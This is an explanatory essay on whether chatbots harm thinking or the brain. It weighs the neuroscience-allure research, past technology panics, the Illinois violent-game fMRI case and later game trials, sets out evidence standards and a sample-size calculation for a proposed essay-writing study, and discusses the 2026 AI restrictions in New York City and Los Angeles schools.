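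Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, come from practice. Basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, are general capacities that people use to learn and exercise skills. Cash and colleagues expect that people who hand a whole skill over to an AI will have more trouble learning it or will get worse at it. As a possible example of such decline, they cite the study of endoscopists, whose detection rate without AI fell from about 28 per cent of patients to 22 per cent. They are less worried about basic abilities, because these hardly respond to training.

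This is close to Pinker's 2010 argument, and it is only partly reassuring. Extra practice might not raise an ability even if losing all practice would lower it, just as extra vitamins do little for a well-fed person but a lack of them causes disease. Cash and colleagues also note that schooling seems to be associated with modest changes in basic abilities. If schooling improves those abilities, a chatbot that did most of a child's schoolwork could plausibly deprive the child of some of the benefit. Cash and colleagues leave open what decades of use, or use in early childhood, might do.

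### Why brain language persuades

People often mention the brain when it adds nothing to their point. Skeptic's *The Rise of Decorative Neuroscience* gives the example of the wellness-blog claim that a walk will "regulate your nervous system". This just means that a walk may reduce stress, which can be tested by measuring people's stress.

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether this kind of decoration works. Participants read about psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, and rated an explanation of each. A good explanation gave a reason, in this case that people have trouble seeing another person's point of view, while a bad one only restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which added nothing to the explanation.

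The 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students in the study rated bad explanations more highly when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when irrelevant neuroscience was added.

This result has mostly held up. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated the test five times. In the combined new and original results, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study of 430 people, in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. It also cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with 13,800 participants,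 that found a mild effect on laypeople.

A separate claim from 2008, that pictures of brains persuade people, has done much worse. McCabe and Castel found that readers agreed more with an article about using brain scans to detect criminals when a picture of a brain appeared beside it. Michael and colleagues wanted to build on this finding but had trouble reproducing it, so they ran ten experiments with 1,971 people. In the combined data from these experiments and the original study, the picture raised agreement by only 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original study alone.

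Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also found little evidence that brain images have undue influence. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested words and pictures together. Irrelevant neuroscience text improved people's ratings of explanations, and adding a picture improved them no further. The neuroscience text in newspaper articles is therefore probably a bigger concern than the colourful brain scans beside it.

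It is still unclear why neuroscience terms make explanations more appealing. Jargon and complexity play a part but don't fully explain it, according to Scientific American's *People Love the Brain for the Wrong Reasons*. One idea is that people prefer any explanation that refers to a more basic science, such as an explanation of biology that mentions chemistry. But Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, did not find this general preference in three preregistered experiments, and FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* lists another failed replication. Neuroscience may have some special appeal, or the effect may be changing over time, as Wilson and colleagues suggest.

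People's existing beliefs also affect how they judge brain research. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), participants read about an invented brain study. They judged it sound when the result agreed with their beliefs and criticised the same study when it did not. A parent who already dislikes a child's phone is therefore easily persuaded by a scan that seems to show harm.

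The effect is mild, and finding an explanation satisfying is very different from giving up a phone because of it. But many readers will probably be more impressed by the finding that ChatGPT weakens brain connectivity than by the finding that people who copy an essay can't quote it, although the second is much easier to interpret.

### Earlier alarms and this one

Some people are tempted to conclude from a record like this that worries about chatbots will prove unfounded. Feifer (2018), who studied old fears of new technology for the podcast Pessimists Archive, allowed that fears about screens might be justified. But he argued in the Washington Post that the impact of innovations is "almost never as bad as predicted".

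Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, notes that philosophers in ancient Greece worried about writing, and that people in the 18th century worried about addiction to novels. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency. His work helped to bring in legal restrictions on comics, but teenagers continued to be aggressive.

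Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology spreads and people begin to worry, often linking it to some change in society that they already dislike. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory from the last technology to build on, so they start again by asking whether the new one harms children in general. Before they get far with better questions, such as which uses harm which children, a newer technology arrives and people start to worry about that instead.

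The last stage weakens the argument from false alarms. In Orben's account, people stopped worrying about radio and comics because they had something newer to worry about, not because research had calmed their fears. People therefore dropped many of these alarms, which doesn't prove that the alarms were false. Orben also thinks somebody will eventually invent a harmful technology. The University of Cambridge reports that Orben and J. Nathan Matias have more recently argued that research on online harms, including those from AI, moves too slowly to hold companies to account.

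Famous panics are not a random sample of warnings, because people who collect them choose the ones that now sound ridiculous. Warnings about cigarettes and leaded petrol came true, so collectors leave them out. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless alarms about health or the environment. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, which required that a government had acted on the risk and that later evidence had shown with high confidence that the risk did not exist. In about a third of the cases, the risk was real.

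That count shows how easily true alarms can end up on a list of false ones, but it does not show that false alarms are rare. Hansen and Tickner put alarms that never led to regulation, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, in a separate category, and most fears about media would belong there too. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also objected that an earlier version of the analysis used questionable criteria to label very uncertain risks as real.

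The best-known brain claims became famous partly because they were alarming, so they are not a random sample. A small study with a startling result gets more attention than a large one with a dull result. Neuroscience as a whole may have a better record than the claims that made headlines.

An alarm can also be right even if research has failed to confirm it. Suppose a technology lowers everyone's test scores by 0.1 standard deviations. A study of 100 users and 100 non-users would have only about an 11 per cent chance of detecting this effect. But in a country with ten million pupils, about 110,000 more pupils would score below a mark that 5 per cent previously failed to reach.

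*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that even good experiments on individuals can miss slow effects, or effects on a whole society. Smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial could make cigarettes look healthy. People who stop using the language app Duolingo for a week keep most of what they know, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. People also affect one another, so a pupil who gives up chatbots for a month may still sit in a class where everyone else uses one and the teacher has changed the homework to suit.

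Short trials, such as the two-week block on mobile internet, could miss slow effects. But that possibility is not evidence of harm, and someone could use it to defend any fear, whatever a study found. Slow effects can also sometimes be measured, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did for early television by comparing whole cities.

### How a chatbot differs from a search engine

Even if every earlier alarm had been false, that would be reassuring about chatbots only to the extent that they resemble the older technologies. In some ways a chatbot is a conversational search engine. People ask it for facts, and they probably remember less of an answer when they expect to be able to ask again.

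But people using a search engine traditionally had to open several pages, compare them and put together an answer. A chatbot can do all of that for them. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people learned about a topic with either Google or an AI, then had to advise a friend without any help. The AI group learned less and gave shorter, less distinctive advice, which raters found less helpful. They had also spent less time learning, which may explain some of the difference.

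A satnav is a closer comparison in one respect, because it does the reasoning as well as supplying the facts. But it only chooses routes, whereas a chatbot can read, do arithmetic, program and write letters for a person. Each loss of skill might be as narrow as Pinker would predict, but the losses could still add up if the person stops practising many skills at once.

A chatbot's mistakes are also harder to notice than a satnav's. A driver finds out fairly soon that a satnav has chosen a dead end, but someone who no longer practises a skill may never spot a chatbot's error. In Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij warns of a "downward spiral" in which people rely on chatbots, lose expertise and become worse at catching the chatbots' errors.

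Unlike a satnav, however, a chatbot can teach by explaining a method, setting exercises and holding back the answer. In some experiments, students learned more with a chatbot than without one. So chatbots could plausibly do more harm than search engines, or more good, but EEG recordings are hard to interpret either way.

### How far to discount the next brain claim

Television, web search, phones, satnavs and chatbots have all attracted claims that they damage the brain. If nearly every popular technology attracts such a claim, another one can't be strong evidence of harm. Suppose that these claims appear for 95 per cent of technologies that harm thinking and for 80 per cent of those that don't. The Bayes factor is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that chatbots harm thinking should raise that to about 54 per cent after hearing a claim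 of harm based on a new brain study. The 95 and 80 per cent figures are invented, but the record makes it hard to argue for a much wider gap.

A large study that measured people's abilities as well as their brains would deserve more weight, because it would be much more likely to find harm if harm existed.

The record is no reason to go below 50 per cent, either. Past failures should lower people's confidence in brain measurements as evidence, but leave their opinion of chatbots roughly where the other evidence had put it. That evidence includes randomised experiments in which people did worse on their own after using a chatbot. These experiments give parents a good reason, even if they ignore every headline about EEG, not to let a chatbot do a child's fractions.

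## What evidence a neural claim about chatbots should have

In 2005, a US federal court had to judge whether brain scans showed that violent video games harm children. Illinois had made it a crime to sell or rent these games to anyone under 18. The law said, as one of its reasons, that children who play them are more likely to have reduced activity in the frontal lobes, which it described as responsible for controlling behaviour. The games industry sued in the District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. In *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Blagojevich*, Judge Matthew Kennelly heard a psychologist from each side explain the scans.

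### Two experts on the same scans

William Kronenberger, a clinical psychologist at Indiana University, testified for the state. His team had used fMRI to scan teenagers with and without behaviour disorders, and had divided each group by how much media violence they had seen. In the scanner, the teenagers did a task that takes some self-control. They saw a number such as 444 and had to say how many digits it had instead of reading it out.

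Among the teenagers without disorders, those who had seen little media violence showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and in one part of the left frontal lobe. Those who had seen a lot showed activity in a different part of the left frontal lobe, which was also active in teenagers with disorders.

Howard Nusbaum, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Chicago, testified for the industry. He objected that Kronenberger had assumed each brain area goes with a particular behaviour, which is the assumption behind reverse inference. Kronenberger had also assumed that less activity means something is wrong, when people may show less activity because they have become expert at a task or are doing it another way. Nusbaum added that the published images combined everyone's scans, and that such composites can show activity where no individual had any.

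Nusbaum's best objection concerned a second experiment, in which the teenagers watched a simulated game and pressed a button whenever they would have acted. This time, the teenagers who had seen a lot of media violence showed activity in the part of the frontal lobe that had been active in the others in the first experiment, and the others showed activity in the part that had looked disordered. Kronenberger argued that a different task makes different demands. Nusbaum agreed, but replied that a real deficit should appear in both experiments.

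The judge found Nusbaum persuasive and wrote that there was "barely any evidence at all" for the claim about the frontal lobes. Kronenberger had conceded that his studies showed only a correlation. He had not considered other explanations for lower activity, and his published research was about media violence in general, not games. The judge also wrote that the legislature was wrong to say that the frontal lobes control behaviour. That was an overstatement, since earlier research had linked injuries in these areas to aggression.

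The state's other evidence, on aggression, was little stronger. In most of the experiments, people played for 10 to 75 minutes, and the judge found no evidence that any effect lasted much longer than the game. The judge also raised the possibility that aggressive children simply like violent games. These objections are similar to the four steps that a neural harm claim has to meet, although the judge reached them without using those steps.

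The court blocked the law. According to a later federal court order, *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2007), Illinois appealed only over a companion law on sexually explicit games, so no higher court reviewed the brain scans in this case.

The ruling does not show that violent games are harmless. American courts treat games as speech, and a state must meet a very demanding standard to restrict speech because of its content. When the Supreme Court struck down a similar California law in *Brown, et al. v. Entertainment Merchants Assn. et al* (2011), it held that the state bears the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Evidence of a real but modest harm could easily fail that test.

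### Two randomised trials of violent games

Better evidence came later, when researchers had people play violent games for weeks. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 90 adults to play the violent game Grand Theft Auto V, the peaceful game The Sims 3, or no game. Both gaming groups had to play for at least half an hour a day for eight weeks, and each averaged more than 30 hours in total. Everyone took a large set of tests at the start, after the eight weeks, and two months after that.

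The researchers analysed 52 scores, including measures of aggression, empathy and self-control, from the 77 people who finished. They compared the violent-game group with each of the other two groups at each of the two later sessions, which made 208 tests (52 × 4). About ten of these would be expected to be significant by chance. Eight were significant, only three of them in the direction of harm, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

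Kühn and colleagues overstated this result when they called it strong evidence against harm. Their Bayes factors in favour of no effect were on average not far above 1, which is weak evidence by the usual convention, though they note that their method of averaging may understate the strength of the evidence. Each group had only about 25 people. The researchers also didn't control how violently people played, and Grand Theft Auto lets players wander around without hurting anyone.

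*Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* (Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) avoided some of these problems. Its participants were 89 men aged 18 to 35 who had played no violent games for at least a year. Half played a version of Grand Theft Auto V in which their task was to kill as many characters as possible, and they killed 2,845 each on average. The other half played a version without the violence and photographed the characters instead. Both groups played for seven hours over two weeks.

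Before and after those two weeks, the men lay in an fMRI scanner and watched another person apparently receive painful and painless electric shocks. They rated how painful each shock was for the other person and how unpleasant it was to watch. If violent games numb empathy, the men who had spent seven hours killing characters in a game should have responded less to the painful shocks.

Their response to the other person's pain fell by only about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale relative to the photographers'. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect was about 3 for ratings of the other person's pain, nearly 8 for ratings of unpleasantness, and from about 2 to 7 for activity in brain areas linked to empathy.

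The brain measurements were much less reliable than the ratings. A man who gave high ratings in the first session tended to give them in the second as well, with correlations of 0.77 for pain and 0.91 for unpleasantness. For brain activity the correlations were about zero, so a man's first scan did not help predict his second. Lengersdorff and colleagues calculated that they had an 85 per cent chance of finding an effect of 0.3 standard deviations with the unpleasantness ratings, but only a 14 per cent chance with the scans. They say that the scans alone would not have been convincing.

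Neither trial tested exactly what Illinois had claimed, because both studied adults and neither repeated Kronenberger's scans. Lengersdorff and colleagues point out that regular players can play for 16 hours in two weeks, more than double the playing time in their trial. The wider debate about aggression also continues. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* cites several meta-analyses that link violent games to aggression, and argues that because the typical effect is not large, some studies are bound to miss it.

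The trials make large effects on adults' empathy or aggression unlikely, but they don't rule out small effects or effects on children. Roy and Coll (2024), in *Exploring the impact of violence in video games*, summarise Lengersdorff's result as a finding about a few weeks of play in inexperienced male gamers, which is more careful than most headlines about chatbots and the brain have been.

### Four wordings and what each one needs

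People who write about chatbots and the brain tend to conflate four claims that each need different evidence. They may start by describing a measurement taken while someone is using a chatbot and, a few sentences later, claim brain damage.

| Wording | Design | Comparison group | Outcome | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain activity differs during use" | Random assignment, or the same people both ways in random order | People doing the same task without a chatbot, with similar typing and reading | One brain measure, named beforehand | None |
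| "People learn less" | Random assignment | People who spend as long on the same material without a chatbot | Unaided test on that material | Days or weeks |
| "The ability declines" | Random assignment for months, with tests before and after | People who keep practising without a chatbot | Unaided test on new material, repeated after some practice | Months after chatbot use stops |
| "The brain is damaged" | The same, with brain scans before and after | The same, plus people who neither practise nor use a chatbot | A lost ability, together with a brain change that is known to be an injury | A year or more after use stops |

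The first statement is easy to support and not very interesting, because people's brain activity should differ between writing an essay and pasting one.

Several randomised experiments already support the claim that people learn less of the material when they use a chatbot, at least when it gives them the answers. But failing to learn particular material is different from losing an ability. Someone who follows a satnav may not learn the route, yet still be as good at finding their way as before. To show that chatbot use weakens an ability, an experiment would need to test people on something new.

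Studies of children who are still developing an ability need a different design. Researchers would have to compare children who learn to write with a chatbot to similar children who learn without one, and follow both groups for years.

The extra comparison group in the last row would separate damage from disuse. A person who stops writing may lose some skill, and perhaps a little grey matter, whether the reason is a chatbot, a secretary or a dislike of writing. If people who stopped writing without using a chatbot showed the same brain change as chatbot users, the cause would be disuse rather than damage from the chatbot.

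### Why the brain needs a test beside it

A study that scans people without testing them can support only the first statement, however large and careful it is. Across the men in Lengersdorff's trial, brain activity was not clearly related to the ratings, and activity in one task was not clearly related to activity in the other. The ratings from the two tasks were modestly correlated (0.23 and 0.28). If the researchers had measured only brain activity, they would have had a noisy measure with no obvious connection to how the men felt about another person's pain.

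Researchers should also test the same people whose brains they measure. If one study finds weaker connectivity in some chatbot users and another finds lower test scores in different users, readers are likely to assume that the first finding explains the second.

Researchers also need to decide what a change would mean before they see it. Kronenberger's two experiments linked high exposure to opposite patterns, but the state presented both as evidence of harm. A team that counts a rise or a fall in any of several EEG bands as a bad sign has several chances of a false alarm. If it commits beforehand to a fall in one particular band, its chance of a false alarm is 2.5 per cent, half the usual 5 per cent, because a rise no longer counts.

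Writing down the hypothesis isn't enough, though, because a brain recording goes through many stages of processing before anyone can use it to test the hypothesis. In a study published in 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same fMRI scans, which *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes as coming from 108 people making risky decisions. They asked every team the same nine questions about whether a certain brain area showed significant activity. All the hypotheses were fixed in advance, but no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

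Most teams agreed on four of the nine questions, with 84 per cent saying yes to one and only about 6 per cent saying yes to each of the other three. On the remaining five, between about a fifth and more than a third said yes, according to figures in *The Failure of Blobology*, so a reader who saw only one team's paper could have got either answer. Researchers in the field who bet on the results beforehand expected a larger number of significant findings than the teams reported.

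This study does not prove that brain imaging is hopeless, though people often cite it that way. *Go Figure* points out that many of the teams' full statistical maps were strongly correlated before anyone applied a cut-off for significance. Much of the disagreement arose when the teams had to turn similar maps into yes-or-no answers, so researchers should publish the whole map along with their answer. But headlines report the yes-or-no answers, which varied between teams.

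EEG has the same weakness. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* lists choices that earlier studies found to affect EEG results, including the number of electrodes, the filters and the settings for measuring connectivity. For fNIRS, which tracks blood oxygen with light, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports 38 separate analyses of shared data, in which teams agreed less about hypotheses with weak support in earlier research. Most neural claims about chatbots also have weak support in earlier research, because hardly anyone had studied the question before 2023.

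A useful preregistration for an EEG study would specify the electrodes, the limits of the frequency band, the method for removing blinks, the minimum amount of clean recording per person and the final statistical test. Committing to these choices in advance stops researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result, though it doesn't guarantee that the analysis is the best one. They can still report other analyses if they label them as exploratory.

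### A study worth doing

In a better study of essay writing, researchers might recruit 470 first-year students and have each of them write an essay every week for four months in a supervised room. They would randomly assign each student to write with or without a chatbot. Before assigning the groups, they would have everyone write one essay unaided to measure how well each student wrote at the start.

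For the next three months, the researchers try to keep both groups from using chatbots for writing. Then everyone gets a topic that is new to them, an hour to read and an hour to write an essay with no tools. Good essays win prize money, so that people have a reason to try. The markers don't know who was in which group. A week later, after some practice, everyone repeats the test on another new topic, to check whether any loss came only from being out of practice.

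The researchers record EEG from both groups during the first of these two tests. Both groups are now reading and typing in the same way, which removes one of the problems with the MIT study. The researchers might predict that theta at the front of the head will rise less in the former chatbot users when they move from an easy passage to a hard one. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers write down this prediction and state that a larger rise would count against it, so they can't later explain a larger rise as the brain "compensating".

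The number of students depends on how small a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the gap in the first experiment with phones on desks, is a sensible target. It is small for one student but matters to a university. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, the usual approximation is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 233

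The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 1.28 from the 90 per cent power. A slightly more exact calculation gives about 235 students per group, or 470 in all.

The MIT study had 18 people per group. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.95 standard deviations, large enough that a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other about three-quarters of the time. If the real difference were 0.3 standard deviations, they would have about a one in seven chance of detecting it, and their estimate would have to be at least 0.68, more than twice the real difference, to reach statistical significance.

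In practice, 235 students per group may be too few. If a quarter of the students drop out, the researchers need to start with about 315 per group. If half of each group ignored their instructions and this halved the average difference to 0.15, the study would need about 940 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number of students needed. Adjusting for marks on the first essay, written before the lottery, can lower the requirement. If those marks correlate at 0.7 with marks on the last essay, the adjustment cuts it roughly in half, from 235 to about 120 per group.

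The essays would also take much less time to collect than the EEG recordings. All 470 students could write in exam halls on one afternoon, but recording each of them for two hours would take 940 hours of laboratory time.

If the former chatbot users write worse essays on both occasions but the theta prediction fails, the researchers have found a harm that outlasted use by three months, and the brain measure has added nothing. If theta changes as predicted but the essays are equally good, they have found a difference in the brain but no sign of harm. If both predictions come true, the EEG might help explain the worse essays, especially if the students with the smallest rise in theta also wrote the worst ones. Even this wouldn't establish brain damage, because people who are out of practice might show the same pattern.

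Finding no difference would be useful too. With 235 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.18 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If the two groups scored the same, the study would rule out all but a fairly small effect of one term's use, though not an effect of ten years' use.

### The case for not waiting

An obvious objection to this standard is that the studies take too long. The study above would take well over a year from recruitment to results, and a study of children learning to write would take many more. Meanwhile, chatbot use is spreading, and the chatbot in the trial will probably be out of date before the results are published. It may soon be hard to find students for the group without a chatbot. If chatbots do harm children's abilities, scientists might not document the harm until those children have grown up.

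Justice Samuel Alito made a similar argument in the Californian case. He agreed that the law on violent games could not stand, but criticised the Supreme Court's majority for too little caution about a new technology whose effects might "become apparent only with time". The majority replied that studies of these games had failed to show what the state needed to prove.

I think the reply about delay is right about rules but wrong about claims. People often have to act before they know, and whether they should depends on the harm of being wrong in either direction as well as on the strength of the evidence. Suppose that keeping chatbots out of a classroom for a year would lose pupils one unit of learning if chatbots are good for them, and save three units if chatbots are bad for them. Then the rule is worth having as long as the chance that they are bad is above 25 per cent (because 0.25 ×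 3 = 0.75 × 1). These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning a school could sensibly adopt a rule on evidence far too weak for a scientific paper.

Urgency does not make it more likely that chatbots damage the brain, so it is no reason to lower the standard of evidence for saying that they do. Claiming damage too early may also weaken the case for a sensible rule. Illinois relied heavily on the finding about frontal lobes because the brain research was new, but that finding turned out to be the least supported part of its case.

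### Two school districts in September 2026

The two largest school districts in the United States provide examples of rules that can be justified without a claim about the brain. Gould (2026) reported in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that New York City planned a one-year pause on all student use of AI up to eighth grade, when pupils are about 13. The pause would cover about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils. High schools could still use AI in limited ways for topics such as career readiness, and the plan exempted technology that helps pupils with disabilities and those learning English.

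Los Angeles went further and restricted generative AI for pupils of all ages. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reported that software now blocked it on district-issued laptops and tablets, which surprised parents and the school board. The restriction covers the 2026–27 school year while the district develops new guidelines, according to *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students* (Sunil, 2026).

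A district could adopt such a rule because, for example, teachers want to know who wrote the homework, or parents want their children to learn fractions before using a chatbot to do them. Whatever their reasons, these two districts did not have to show that chatbots damage anyone's brain. Evidence that pupils learn less when a chatbot gives them the answers is a fair reason for a temporary limit.

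Both rules also look easy to reverse, because both districts have reversed similar ones before. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it the following month. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy.

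It is less clear that the rules do little harm. Some pupils learn more with a good AI tutor than without one, and they lose it for a year. The pupils who lose most may be those whose parents can't help with homework or pay for a human tutor. Blocking chatbots on school laptops may also help less than it seems to, because pupils can still use them on a phone at home. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reports mixed reactions from education experts and students in Los Angeles.

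A temporary rule could at least produce some of the missing evidence. A district that decides to let chatbots back in could use a lottery to choose which schools get them a year early. Pupils at the same school resemble each other, so this takes more children than a lottery among individuals. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools and 100 pupils at each school take the test, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 26 schools in each group, a small number for a district the size of New York. The lottery would test only the effect of using chatbots at school, since pupils in both groups could still use them at home, but it would need no brain scans and few tests beyond those already planned.
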